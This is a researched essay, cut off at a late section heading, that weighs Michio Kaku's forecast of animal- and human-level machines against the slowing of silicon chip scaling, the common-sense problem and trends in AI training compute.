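# Machines as smart as animals or humans this century: the end of Moore's law, the common-sense problem and the evidence on timing

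## The claim and the terms it rests on

In *Physics of the Impossible* (2008), the theoretical physicist and popular science writer Michio Kaku asked whether any known law of physics forbids the devices of science fiction, such as force fields, teleporters, starships and robots. He found none that forbids thinking machines, and he forecast that machines at least as smart as animals, and perhaps as smart as people or smarter, could exist "perhaps even late in this century". In an abridged version of the text, *Will computers eventually surpass us in intelligence?*, Kaku makes this conditional on whether "we can overcome the collapse of Moore's law and the commonsense problem".

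Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. The common-sense problem is the difficulty of giving machines the unstated everyday knowledge that people use, and the ability to apply it in new situations.

Kaku's sentence treats the collapse of Moore's law as an obstacle to these machines, though a quick reading can make it seem like one of two things that must happen before they arrive. He expected the collapse to come anyway, around 2020, and saw it as a threat because computers might then stop improving while they were still well short of a brain. Overcoming it means finding another way to get more computing power.

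Kaku classes thinking machines as "Class I impossibilities", things that nobody can build today but that break no known law of physics. In Prospect's *The impossible made possible*, an essay from about the time of the book, he estimates that Class I technologies are a few decades to a century away. Class II, which includes time machines, is centuries to millennia away, and Class III covers things that do violate known physics, such as perpetual motion. The magazine Skeptic's account of the book also places robots in Class I but gives the wait as a century or two. Under either estimate, the classification is very little help in dating thinking machines, since Class I also includes antimatter engines and starships. It means that the remaining obstacles are research and engineering, and any information about timing has to come from the two conditions.

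### Versions of the claim, from the 1990s to 2026

Kaku had been naming the same two obstacles for about a decade. They appear in The Independent's *Technological Notes*, an article he wrote around his book *Visions* (1997). The article dates from the late 1990s, since Kaku describes a single rover as being on Mars at the time, and Sojourner, the first rover to work there, landed in July 1997.

In that article, Kaku argues against the forecast by some AI researchers that robots would surpass human intelligence by 2050. He puts the brain's speed at more than 500 trillion bytes per second and accepts that chips would match it by about 2050 if their power kept doubling, but he doesn't expect the doubling to continue. He writes that by 2020 transistors will approach the size of coils of DNA, a scale at which silicon is not stable, and physicists will have to fall back on "very speculative designs":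 computers that work with laser beams, DNA, proteins, single electrons or quantum states. (Silicon is still in use in 2026, though its transistors shrink more slowly.) He also raises the common-sense problem, citing an estimate that a robot would need several hundred million statements of everyday knowledge before it could reason like a child.

He adds that computers see badly, a third obstacle that is missing from the 2008 sentence. If a Martian swatted the rover with a tentacle, he writes, the rover would take several hours to recognise that the tentacle was not a rock. For 2050 he predicts chips in clothes, walls and perhaps human bodies, and conversation with computers in a "highly stylised and simple English", but not robot butlers. Chatbots had surpassed the prediction about conversation by the early 2020s.

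Kaku returned to the problem of vision in a later talk on the future of work for the video site Big Think. He says that robots may see a hundred times better than people do but don't understand what they see. A robot detects lines, circles and pixels but has no idea of a chair. He calls this the problem of pattern recognition and lists it first, with common sense second, as "the major problem". SuperSummary's *Part 1, Chapters 6-10 Summary* describes the 2008 book as treating pattern recognition alongside common sense, but it is a study guide and so weak evidence. If it is right, Kaku's two-obstacle sentence condenses his own chapter.

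In September 2010 Kaku told Big Think that the best robots of the day were at the level of insects. He predicted that they would reach the level of mice, then dogs and cats, and would be about as smart as monkeys by the end of the century. He gave much the same sequence (mouse, rat, cat, dog, monkey) in the World Economic Forum's *Physicist Michio Kaku has some powerful predictions for the future* (2018), and put a robot takeover another hundred years away.

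*Physics of the Future* (2011) gives a more hopeful date and discusses the difficulties at greater length. In it, Kaku puts robots as smart as humans "close to the end of the century". That is hard to reconcile with his prediction about monkeys the previous year, unless he expected very fast progress from monkey-level to human-level intelligence. I can only guess what he intended, but his published dates are loose enough that I would not rely on any one of them to within a few decades.

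The book gives six reasons for so late a date. Two bloggers quote them at length in order to argue with them: jlcarroll, in *Roadblocks to the Singularity?*, and Cannon (2011), in *Speculating Around Speculative Singularity Roadblocks*. (The singularity is the supposed point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow.) In short form the six are:

1. Moore's law will slow and might stop around 2020–2025, so nobody can reliably calculate computer speeds beyond that.
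2. Speed is not intelligence. A computer that does 10^16 calculations per second still needs the right software.
3. A robot may be able to build a faster copy of itself, but it is not clear that it can build a smarter one.
4. Hardware may improve exponentially while software does not, because basic research moves in jumps with long quiet stretches between them.
5. Reverse engineering the brain, that is, mapping its wiring and working out what the wiring does, will probably take until late in the century.
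6. Machines will not suddenly become conscious. They will climb a scale slowly.

Common sense is not on the list, though it could fall under the point about software. Not all six points bear on the 2008 claim. Whether a robot can build a smarter robot matters for runaway self-improvement, but much less for whether people can build one smart machine. jlcarroll answers that question by saying he can easily write a checkers program that plays better than he does. On consciousness, he says every believer in the singularity he knows already agrees with Kaku, so it is hardly a roadblock.

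Kaku points to the worm *C. elegans*. Scientists had mapped its 302 nerve cells and roughly 6,000 connections by 1986, but decades later they still did not understand how the worm works. jlcarroll replies that the missing piece is a good model of the single nerve cell, and that the rest is a matter of scale. He expects a full brain simulation by 2050 at the latest. Both assume that machine intelligence requires copying the brain. Kaku's 2008 text instead supposes neural networks that learn, which they can do without anyone first mapping a brain.

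Since the arrival of ChatGPT, Kaku has kept to both his old themes. He told CNN (2023) that chatbots are "glorified tape recorders" that splice together snippets of human writing and cannot tell true from false: "That has to be put in by a human." This is close to the common-sense complaint of the 1990s. He was judging the chatbots of August 2023, so the remark is poor evidence about systems three years newer. In the same interview, he named quantum computing as the next stage after the digital chip. Michio Kaku's official website (2026) lists a December 2025 television appearance on AI as a "double-edged sword", which concerned its ethics and benefits more than its timing.

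### What the words mean

Kaku uses "Moore's law" loosely, to mean that computer power doubles every 18 months. Stated more strictly, the law says that transistor counts double every two years. Over the twelve years from 2008 to 2020, computer power would grow 256-fold at Kaku's rate, while transistor counts would grow 64-fold at the stricter one. Computing power can also keep rising after transistors stop shrinking, because a company can buy more chips or design them better for a particular job.

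Engineers usually measure that power in FLOP/s. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 3.7 times 0.52, and FLOP/s is how many of these a machine does each second. Kaku's figure for the brain is 500 trillion bytes per second. A byte is a quantity of data, so converting this figure into FLOP/s requires further assumptions about what the brain does with the data.

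A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. A neural network is a program that gets its abilities from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Kaku's sentence does not account for such systems, which matters because they get whatever common sense they have from text, without anyone entering it statement by statement.

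Kaku explains common sense mostly by example. People know that water is wet, that strings can pull but not push, that mothers are older than their daughters and that the dead do not come back the next day. These are different sorts of knowledge. A cat has some practical understanding of water and string, but presumably doesn't know that mothers are older than their daughters.

"As smart as animals" means little without a named species, since Kaku's own ladder runs from insects to monkeys. A usable definition of animal-level intelligence is performance comparable to that of a named species at perceiving, moving, learning and solving problems in unfamiliar physical surroundings. Human-level intelligence is performance comparable to that of people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasters disagree about whether the standard should be an average worker or a top professional, and whether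 it should cover manual work as well as desk work, so a predicted date is nearly useless without its definition.

### Whether the two conditions are necessary or sufficient

Read literally, Kaku's sentence commits him to very little. He writes that the machines "could" exist if people overcome both obstacles, and he adds a "perhaps" to machines as smart as humans and another to the date. It is hard to think of anything that might happen before 2100 that would contradict this. A testable version needs to state more firmly whether overcoming the obstacles would be enough, and whether the machines could arrive even if the obstacles remained.

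Overcoming the end of Moore's law and solving the common-sense problem would not be enough, by Kaku's own account. By 2011 he had added software, brain research and self-improvement to his list, and elsewhere he adds pattern recognition. Stretching "the common-sense problem" to cover all the software an intelligent machine needs would rescue the claim, but it would also leave the forecast empty, because the condition would then amount to "if we work out how to do it".

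Whether the conditions are necessary depends on how one reads them. If overcoming the collapse of Moore's law means keeping the transistor count doubling, it is not necessary, because, as jlcarroll argued against the 2011 list, computers working in parallel can go on gaining performance even if nothing replaces Moore's law. Overcoming the collapse is trivially necessary if it means having enough computing power for the job, but then it may not be much of an obstacle. If a brain's work requires little enough computing, computers were already powerful enough before the collapse.

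Kaku attaches the same two conditions to human-level and animal-level machines, although these are quite different achievements. Human-level machines need common sense almost by definition, since a system without it would fail at many ordinary tasks. Animal-level machines need only the physical part of common sense, so several hundred million written statements would be irrelevant to them.

### What would count for and against it

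The claim becomes more plausible if the computing power available to AI developers keeps growing for years after transistors stop shrinking at the old rate, and less plausible if growth stalls while machines still need far more computing power than they have. Common sense is best judged by how a machine performs in situations nobody prepared it for. Saying that water is wet shows little, because the sentence appears so often online, but a robot that coped in an unfamiliar house as well as a cat does would show much more.

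If both obstacles were overcome and machines still could not match a rat, let alone a person, Kaku would have left out something more important. If a human-level machine appeared that still plainly lacked common sense, solving the common-sense problem would not have been necessary, though it is difficult to picture such a machine.

The phrase "perhaps even late in this century" puts the optimistic end of Kaku's range in the 2080s or 2090s. A human-level machine in the 2030s would fit the wording of his claim, but it would also show that he had badly overrated the obstacles. The machines might also not arrive in his order. He assumes that a machine will pass the mouse and the dog on its way to the human, as if intelligence were a single quantity. A system that proves theorems but cannot clear a table is above the human level in one respect and below the cat's in another, so there is no single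 answer to whether it is "as smart as" an animal or a person.

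## Why silicon chips stop improving, and how far along that is

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. Current runs along a short strip of silicon, the channel, from one contact (the source) to another (the drain). A thin layer of insulator separates the channel from a metal electrode above it, the gate. Voltage on the gate lets current through, and without that voltage the channel is supposed to block it. A computer stores and processes 1s and 0s as the states of these switches, so it works only if "on" and "off" stay clearly different.

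For decades engineers improved chips mainly by making transistors smaller. With each generation, twice as many fitted on the same piece of silicon, each one switched faster, and the chip ran no hotter. In the mid-2000s smaller transistors began to make chips hotter, which also stopped the rise in speed. But the number of transistors per unit of area kept growing quickly until about 2020 and is still growing slowly. Kaku's phrase "the collapse of Moore's law" covers all of these changes, which makes his dates harder to judge.

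### How current leaks through a closed switch

In the "off" state, the channel contains an energy barrier. Some electrons have enough heat energy to go over it, and others tunnel through it. Tunnelling is a quantum effect that occurs because an electron behaves partly like a wave, and the wave fades gradually inside the barrier instead of stopping at its edge. If the barrier is thin, the electron has a real chance of turning up on the far side.

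*Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law* (Kumar, 2015) gives a formula for each route. The probability that an electron goes over the barrier is exp(−E/kT), where E is the barrier's height, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, kT is about 0.026 electronvolts (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains by crossing one volt). Lowering the barrier by 0.06 electronvolts therefore lets about ten times as many electrons over.

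The probability of tunnelling is exp(−2a√(2mE)/ħ), where a is the width of the barrier, E is its height, m is the electron's mass and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a barrier one electronvolt high, the probability is about 1 in 800 million at a width of 2 nanometres (a nanometre, nm, is a millionth of a millimetre) and about 1 in 28,000 at 1 nm. Halving the width from 2 nm to 1 nm therefore multiplies the leakage by nearly 30,000. This is why leakage was negligible for decades and then became a serious problem within a few generations of chips.

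The insulator under the gate was the first part to become too thin to work well. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that it was only several atoms thick. At that thickness current leaks through it, a few missing atoms can change how a transistor performs, and small variations in manufacturing make every transistor slightly different. Manufacturers first switched to an insulating material that has the same electrical effect in a thicker layer, and then changed the transistor's shape. In the FinFET, which reached the market around 2012, the channel stands up like a fin and the gate wraps around three sides of it. In the newest chips, the gate completely surrounds each of several stacked silicon sheets. Each design gives the gate more control over the channel, so less current leaks through when the transistor is off.

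The redesigns worked better than the industry expected. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, report that leakage rose from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with one-micrometre features to roughly 10% at 100 nm. In the early 2000s the industry's roadmap predicted that leakage would use more power than switching by the end of the decade, but Ho and colleagues cite a 2013 analysis in which switching still used most of the power and a 2014 analysis that put leakage below 2% of a processor's energy. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) describes leakage as the main consumer of power below 45 nm, but the measurements that Ho and colleagues cite are better evidence than that general statement.

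Leakage still limits what designers can do. According to figures in Ho and colleagues, a typical modern transistor leaks around 10 billionths of an amp, which is 6.5 billionths of a watt at 0.65 volts. If all 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, a chip for AI data centres, leaked this much, the total would be 520 watts, roughly the chip's whole power budget. Designers must keep a working H100's leakage far below this to leave power for computing.

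### Dennard scaling and the voltage that stopped falling

In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM worked out why smaller transistors had not made chips hotter. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency,

where capacitance is the amount of charge the transistor must take on per volt, and frequency is how often it switches. Suppose engineers shrink every length to 0.7 of its old value, which halves the area. Capacitance falls to 0.7. Voltage can also fall to 0.7, so its square falls to 0.49, and frequency can rise by a factor of 1.43. Multiplied together these give 0.49. Each transistor uses half the power and takes up half the area, so a square millimetre of chip produces as much heat as before, with twice the transistors on it and a clock running 43% faster.

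If the voltage stays fixed, the product becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1.43 = 1. Each new transistor then uses as much power as the old one but takes up half the space, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. Even if the designer gives up all the extra speed, that heat rises by about 40%.

The voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor switches on at a certain threshold voltage, and the supply has to exceed that threshold by some margin for the circuit to be fast and reliable. To lower the supply much further, engineers have to lower the threshold too, which lowers the barrier that holds electrons back when the transistor is off. Leakage grows at least tenfold for every 0.06 volts taken off the threshold, according to Kumar's formula. Markov reports that supply voltages fell for many years, then settled between 0.5 and 2 volts. He puts the floor at about 0.2 volts. Circuits that run near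 the threshold may use 100 times less energy, but they are slow.

Markov dates the breakdown to around 2004, imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* to around 2005 and *Bridging the Band Gap* to 2006. (imec is a Belgian research centre that develops chip technology with most of the large manufacturers.) In 2004 Intel abruptly cancelled a processor that would have run at 4 gigahertz, or four billion cycles a second, because it needed awkward cooling. The industry had once expected chips of the 45 nm generation to run at 10 gigahertz, but they reached only 3 to 4. Designers began putting several slower processors on one chip, which helps only when a program's work can be divided. They also had to leave part of each chip idle at any moment to keep it cool.

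Mark Bohr, who directed process architecture at Intel, told Scientific American in about 2015 that traditional scaling, which means making the same structure smaller, had "ended about 10 years ago" (*The Billion-Dollar Race to Reinvent the Computer Chip*). One important part of the collapse therefore happened two to four years before Kaku's 2008 sentence. The performance of a single processor running a single program has come nowhere near doubling every 18 months, the rate Kaku gave, since the mid-2000s.

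Progress in energy efficiency has slowed less than progress in speed. According to Ho and colleagues, operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and have doubled about every 2.7 years since. They estimate that chips of the present kind could still become about 200 times more efficient than those of 2023. That is between seven and eight doublings, so at the recent pace chips would reach the limit in the mid-2040s. The estimate has to cover wires as well as transistors, because most of the energy in a modern chip probably goes into charging wires, whose capacitance per unit of length hardly changes as they shrink. The limit is very uncertain, though. For transistor switching alone, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

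### Printing smaller patterns, and paying for them

Manufacturers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on a silicon wafer, then etching or adding material where the pattern falls. Light spreads as it passes through a lens, which limits how small a spot it can make. For the 193 nm ultraviolet lasers that the industry used until about 2020, the textbook limit is a feature about 69 nm wide.

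Chipmakers got well past that limit with the same lasers by distorting the masks so that the blurred image came out in the right shape, and by printing dense patterns in several passes. They did not have to replace the lasers until about the generation the industry calls 5 nm.

After that, chipmakers needed light with a shorter wavelength, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Lenses absorb it, so the machines must focus it with mirrors alone. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of these machines, and each costs more than $100 million, according to *Moore's Law, past and future*, a post on the physicist Richard Jones's blog, Soft Machines. A version that prints finer features, High-NA EUV, is now available, and Intel plans to use it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia and many others, does not plan to use it before 2030. Its deputy chief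 operating officer, Kevin Zhang, calls the High-NA machines "very, very expensive" in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

A chip factory already cost about $7 billion in 2017, according to *The End of Moore's Law* by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Some manufacturers decided that the next generation was not worth the money. GlobalFoundries, for example, halted its 7 nm process even though no law of optics prevented it from continuing. SIGARCH, the computer architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery, saw this as a sign that other investments might bring better returns than shrinking transistors further.

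### Kaku's explanation by the uncertainty principle

Kaku told Leonard (2011), in *Michio Kaku looks to the physics of the future*, that Moore's law would end because of heat and what he called quantum leakage. He was right about heat, which had already stopped clock speeds from rising several years earlier.

Kaku explains leakage by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a particle cannot have both an exact position and an exact momentum at the same time. In a Salon article quoted by the blog blogtiwul (2011), he writes that the thinnest layer in a computer will be about five atoms across, and that electrons will then leak out of the wires. He gave the same figure ten years later in *As the golden age of silicon comes to an end* (Kaku, 2021), which says that the thinnest layer in a chip may be 20 atoms across and will be five "in the coming years".

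Five atoms is a reasonable figure for the final limit. Neighbouring atoms in silicon are 0.235 nm apart, so five of them span a little over 1 nm. Kumar uses the uncertainty principle to calculate that an electron with the least energy that can record a bit at room temperature needs at least 1.5 nm of space, or about six atoms.

However, the argument doesn't explain why chips stopped improving around 2020. Only the insulator was a few atoms thick. It had reached that thickness before Kaku's 2021 interview, and manufacturers had dealt with the problem by changing materials. The channel is much longer than five atoms, and imec doesn't expect channels shorter than 10 nm, about 40 atoms, until its A2 generation, which comes after everything on its roadmap to 2038. In 2015, Kumar thought the industry would reach the fundamental limits in 30 to 40 years, between 2045 and 2055.

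Some electrons leak because they have enough thermal energy to go over the barrier, which doesn't depend on the uncertainty principle. Heat would probably stop the shrinking before leakage did. Kumar calculates that if a manufacturer packed devices as closely as the uncertainty principle permits and ran them at full speed, each square centimetre would give off 3.7 million watts, about 600 times as much as the same area of the Sun's surface. Kaku is right that both heat and leakage limit chips, but he mostly emphasizes leakage, which has limited them less so far.

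### The roadmaps in 2026

A generation of chip manufacturing is called a process node. Nodes were once named after the length of the transistor gate, but the names stopped matching any real length when FinFETs arrived. The "2 nm" node, N2, has gates about 48 nm apart. The next nodes are called A14, A10 and so on, where A stands for ångström (a tenth of a nanometre), but these numbers don't match real lengths either.

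TSMC (2025) announced that its A14 manufacturing process would enter production in 2028, three years after N2, and fit "more than 20%" more logic (the circuits that calculate, not memory) into the same area. A14 also offers either up to 15% more speed or up to 30% lower power use, whereas under Dennard's rules a new generation brought both gains together. A13 is due a year after A14 and, according to TSMC (2026), reduces the area by 6%.

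Tom's Hardware gives the density gain from N2 to A14 more exactly as 1.23 times for logic and 1.2 times for a typical mixture of logic, memory and analogue circuits. If those gains were repeated every three years, density would double in ten years for logic and a little over eleven for the mixture. The step to A13 is almost the same pace. It cuts area by 6%, which raises density by about 6.4%, and repeating that every year would double density in about eleven years. Under the strict form of Moore's law, density doubles every two years.

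imec's plans go further ahead and are a little more hopeful. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* lists the spacing between gates and the height of a standard cell, the small block of transistors from which designers assemble a chip. Multiplying the two gives a common measure of how much room logic takes up.

| Node | Expected date | Gate spacing (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Product (nm²) | Density relative to N2 |
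|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2025 | 48 | 132 | 6,336 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 4,116 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 3,360 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 | 3.2 |

Density increases by a factor of 3.2 in 13 years, doubling every seven to eight years. Doubling every two years would multiply it by about 90 over the same period.

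Gate spacing contributes very little of the gain. It stays at 42 nm from A10 to A5 and shrinks by less than a fifth over the whole period, while cell height falls by more than 60%. From A7 onwards, imec expects much of the reduction in cell height to come from stacking transistors. Logic circuits use pairs of transistors of opposite types, which now lie side by side. A complementary FET, or CFET, puts one on top of the other. Manufacturers can add only a limited number of layers, and each one makes it harder to remove heat.

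The table describes a plan, and real chips do not match it exactly. Intel's nearest equivalent to N2, for example, has a gate spacing of 50 nm and cells at least 160 nm high. But imec's figure for A14 agrees closely with TSMC's own figure of 1.23, which is some reason to trust the near-term part of the roadmap.

The most distant planned improvements depend on devices that exist only in laboratories. In September 2026, imec reported in *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* that a new way of connecting the lower transistors from the back of the wafer had raised the share that survived manufacture from 45% to 85% and made the current through them five times larger. That is good progress for a research device, but a commercial chip has tens of billions of transistors and can tolerate hardly any failures.

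Beyond A3, silicon itself limits further shrinking. A channel shorter than 10 nm must also be very thin for the gate to control it, but electrons move slowly in very thin silicon, which reduces the "on" current. imec and several chip companies are therefore working on two-dimensional materials, which are crystal sheets about 0.7 nm thick that still carry current well. The best known is molybdenum disulphide.

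These materials are hard to make chips from. Good crystals grow at about 1,000°C, which would ruin a half-finished chip. Engineers may therefore have to grow them on sapphire, then transfer a layer less than a nanometre thick across a whole wafer without tearing it. The surface is so inert that the usual insulators do not stick to it. Changing even one atom in the sheet to adjust its electrical properties disturbs the current much more than it would in silicon. Nobody has found one sheet material that makes good transistors of both types. imec plans to use the sheets first in undemanding parts, such as power switches on the back of the chip, and later in the fastest transistors.

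### Whether transistors are still getting cheaper

In his 1965 article, Moore predicted how many components manufacturers would put on a chip to make the cost per component as low as possible. Michael Mayberry, then Intel's director of components research, told Scientific American that "Cost per function is the game", and that he was not worried about Moore's law. For AI, too, the price of chips matters more than the size of their transistors, because a developer can always buy more chips if they are cheap enough.

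According to James in *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*, the cost of a transistor fell by 20% to 30% a year in the classic period. Kressel, writing for the OECD, compares a transistor that cost $1 in 1960 with a recent chip that has a billion transistors and cost under $3. But most of that fall happened while Dennard scaling still held or soon after, so the comparison doesn't show whether the cost is still falling.

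Those who think transistors have stopped shrinking, or nearly stopped, can point to what manufacturers now pay for smaller features. The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* describes the benefits of shrinking as falling while its costs rise. SIGARCH expects flat scaling to end when neither the cost per transistor nor any gain in speed or energy justifies the next node. But manufacturers keep introducing new nodes and customers keep buying them, so some customers must find them worth the price.

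TSMC's announcements of A14 and A13 include no prices, but A14's density gain is enough to show that transistors are no longer getting 20% to 30% cheaper each year. When a new node doubled density, a finished wafer could cost up to twice as much before transistors became more expensive. A14 increases density by a factor of only 1.2, so its wafers can cost only 20% more than N2 wafers before the same happens, assuming the same share of chips work. If the wafers cost the same, transistors would get about 6% cheaper a year. The remaining dispute is whether the cost per transistor is still falling slowly, flat or rising.

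Whether a new node makes transistors cheaper probably depends on the customer. Markov reported in 2014 that the cost of designing a chip had doubled in a few years and was becoming prohibitive for products with small markets. A company that sells hundreds of millions of phones can spread that cost over far more chips than one that sells a few hundred thousand specialised devices, so the same node may make transistors cheaper for the first company and more expensive for the second. TSMC now has separate lines of nodes for phones, where price matters a lot, and for AI chips, where it matters less. Sales of advanced AI chips are therefore weak evidence that transistors are getting cheaper.

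### Kaku's dates

Kaku has given several dates for the end of silicon's progress. In the 1990s he said 2020, and in 2010 he gave it another ten to fifteen years. *Physics of the Future* gives 2020 to 2025, and the Salon article says "Around 2020 or soon afterward". The Register (2012) reported his prediction of a collapse in "about ten years or so", because heat and leakage would make transistors of five nanometres and below useless. By 2021 he was saying only that Moore's law was slowing and would eventually collapse.

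These dates fit a slowdown well. Jones measures progress by the smallest area a transistor can occupy, which halved every 2.2 years until 2002. The pace had eased slightly by 2009, and FinFETs then kept the trend going for about another decade. According to Soft Machines, density growth has slowed significantly since 2020, the year Kaku had named more than two decades in advance, and has levelled off markedly at the "2 nm" node.

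Kaku's dates and reasons were close to the industry's own forecasts, however. Gordon Moore himself predicted a slowdown in 2003, as *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) notes. Google's *Moore's Law Part 2* (2013) quotes the industry's roadmap for 2012, which forecast that dimensions would fall below 10 nm between 2020 and 2025 and that any transistor of the existing type would be difficult to operate as dimensions approached 5 to 7 nm.

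He was wrong to use the word "collapse". Going by node names, his five-nanometre claim failed in 2020, when "5 nm" chips went into production, and TSMC has since introduced 3 nm and 2 nm nodes. That test is slightly unfair to him, because nothing important in those chips is 5 nm long. In terms of actual lengths, the claim remains untested in mass-produced chips. Laboratory evidence counts against its strong form. *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022) reports that researchers had built a transistor as small as 1 nm by 2016, though one working device is far from a product.

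Much of the disagreement over whether Moore's law is dead comes from people measuring different things. Brooks declared it over in February 2017, by which he meant the doubling of components in a given area by shrinking them. He accused those who answered with charts of calculations per dollar of "a bit of a sleight of hand", because their latest points were graphics chips, which are good at some kinds of work and poor at others. Even by his own measure, he was perhaps three years early. Tom's Hardware, looking at the imec roadmap, concludes that Moore's law "is still here", because stacking and shorter cells will keep raising density. Both can be right, since Brooks means the old pace and method, while Tom's Hardware means only that density will keep rising.

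Moore's law looks stronger than ever by a third measure, the size of a chip package. TSMC joins several chips in one package and measures its size in reticles. A reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once. TSMC makes packages of 5.5 reticles in 2026 and plans packages of 14 for 2028. That would be about 2.5 times as much in two years, faster than Moore's law requires, without any transistor getting smaller. But the customer has to pay for all that silicon and supply it with power.

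The obstacle Kaku described in 2008 arrived about when he said it would, but it has slowed the improvement of chips, not stopped it. If imec's plan works out, smaller and stacked transistors will increase computing power about threefold by 2038. If a thinking machine needs much more than that, the rest will have to come from better designs, more chips or something other than silicon.

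## Where computing power comes from once transistors stop shrinking

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train an AI model, has grown far faster than the number of transistors on a chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of nearly 400 million in fourteen years. The strict form of Moore's law would have multiplied transistor counts by 128 over the same period.

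The computing power used to train the largest AI models kept growing after improvements in chip density slowed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is roughly 1,700 times as much in five years, or a little over fourfold growth a year. Developers rarely publish these numbers now, so someone may already have done a larger run.

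### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A developer who wants more training compute can use more chips, run them for longer or buy faster ones. Epoch AI measured how quickly the number of chips, the training time and the chip speed grew from 2018 onwards, for models that were among the ten largest of their time.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
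| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 16 months |
| Length of training run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 20 months |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 2 years |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× | 6 months |

The three factors multiply to about 3.65 rather than 4.17 because some models lack a figure for one or more of them. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter. Developers may also have learned to keep their chips busier, which would contribute another factor of about 1.1 a year, but that estimate is based on only 22 models.

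If chips had stopped improving but the other two factors had kept growing, training compute would have grown about 2.6-fold a year (1.69 × 1.53), doubling every nine months. In ten years it would have grown 13,000-fold, compared with 415,000-fold with all three factors. Losing a factor of about 30 is serious, but growth would still have been much faster than under Moore's law, which gives 32-fold in ten years. If training runs had also stopped getting longer, the growing number of chips alone would have multiplied compute by about 190 over the decade.

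The counterfactual slightly underestimates how many chips would be in use. Companies retire working chips partly because newer ones do the same job more cheaply. If chips stopped improving, owners would keep the old ones until they wore out, so the same rate of manufacturing would support a larger stock.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers and found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6-fold a year. The performance of the fastest conventional supercomputer grew only 1.45-fold a year between 1994 and 2023. Governments paid for most of those conventional machines and raised their budgets slowly, while companies have invested heavily in AI.

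The computing power of the largest AI data centre doubled every seven months between September 2024 and late May 2026, from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 760,000, according to Epoch AI. The largest site planned for January 2028 would have the power of 3.7 million H100s, which implies doubling about every eight months, slightly slower than before.

### How chips got faster without much more density

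AI chips have doubled in speed about every two years, the pace of the strict Moore's law, even though transistor density no longer grows that fast. Nvidia's V100, the leading AI chip of 2019, had 21 billion transistors. Its H100, which followed in 2022, had 80 billion on a piece of silicon the same size. Transistor density therefore rose nearly fourfold, while the number of 16-bit operations per second rose about eightfold. Most of that gain came from density, and the remaining factor of two came from better design.

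For the next generation, Blackwell, Nvidia reached 208 billion transistors mainly by joining two large pieces of silicon in one package. Each piece has only 30% more transistors than an H100. In the specifications that Epoch AI uses for its list of supercomputers, a Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so nearly all the improvement at that precision came from using more silicon.

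Specialised circuits are one way to improve chip design. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and the sequence of multiplications is known long in advance. An ordinary processor devotes much of its area to fetching and scheduling instructions, whereas an AI chip can use one control circuit to direct thousands of multipliers at once. Further specialisation can still improve efficiency, but not by a great deal. A 2023 study of chip efficiency by Ho and colleagues estimates that an H100 still uses roughly ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier would need.

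Using shorter numbers has helped at least as much. Hardware multiplies two numbers much as people do long multiplication on paper, where every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. Two 16-bit numbers need 256 small products and two 4-bit numbers need 16, so the 4-bit multiplication takes about a sixteenth of the circuitry and energy. Neural networks tolerate the rounding errors surprisingly well. Developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training during the 2010s and early 2020s, then partly to 8-bit, and the newest chips support 4-bit arithmetic. But engineers can halve 4 bits only twice more before they reach a single bit, so this source of improvement is nearly used up.

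Memory matters because moving a number takes far more energy than doing arithmetic on it. In figures collected by Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one bit from ordinary memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as the calculation. To save energy, designers stack memory inside the package, close to the processor, and arrange the work so that the chip uses each number many times before discarding it.

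Counting FLOP/s misses this kind of progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The figure for agents accounts for memory and the links between chips.

### The price of an operation and the energy it takes

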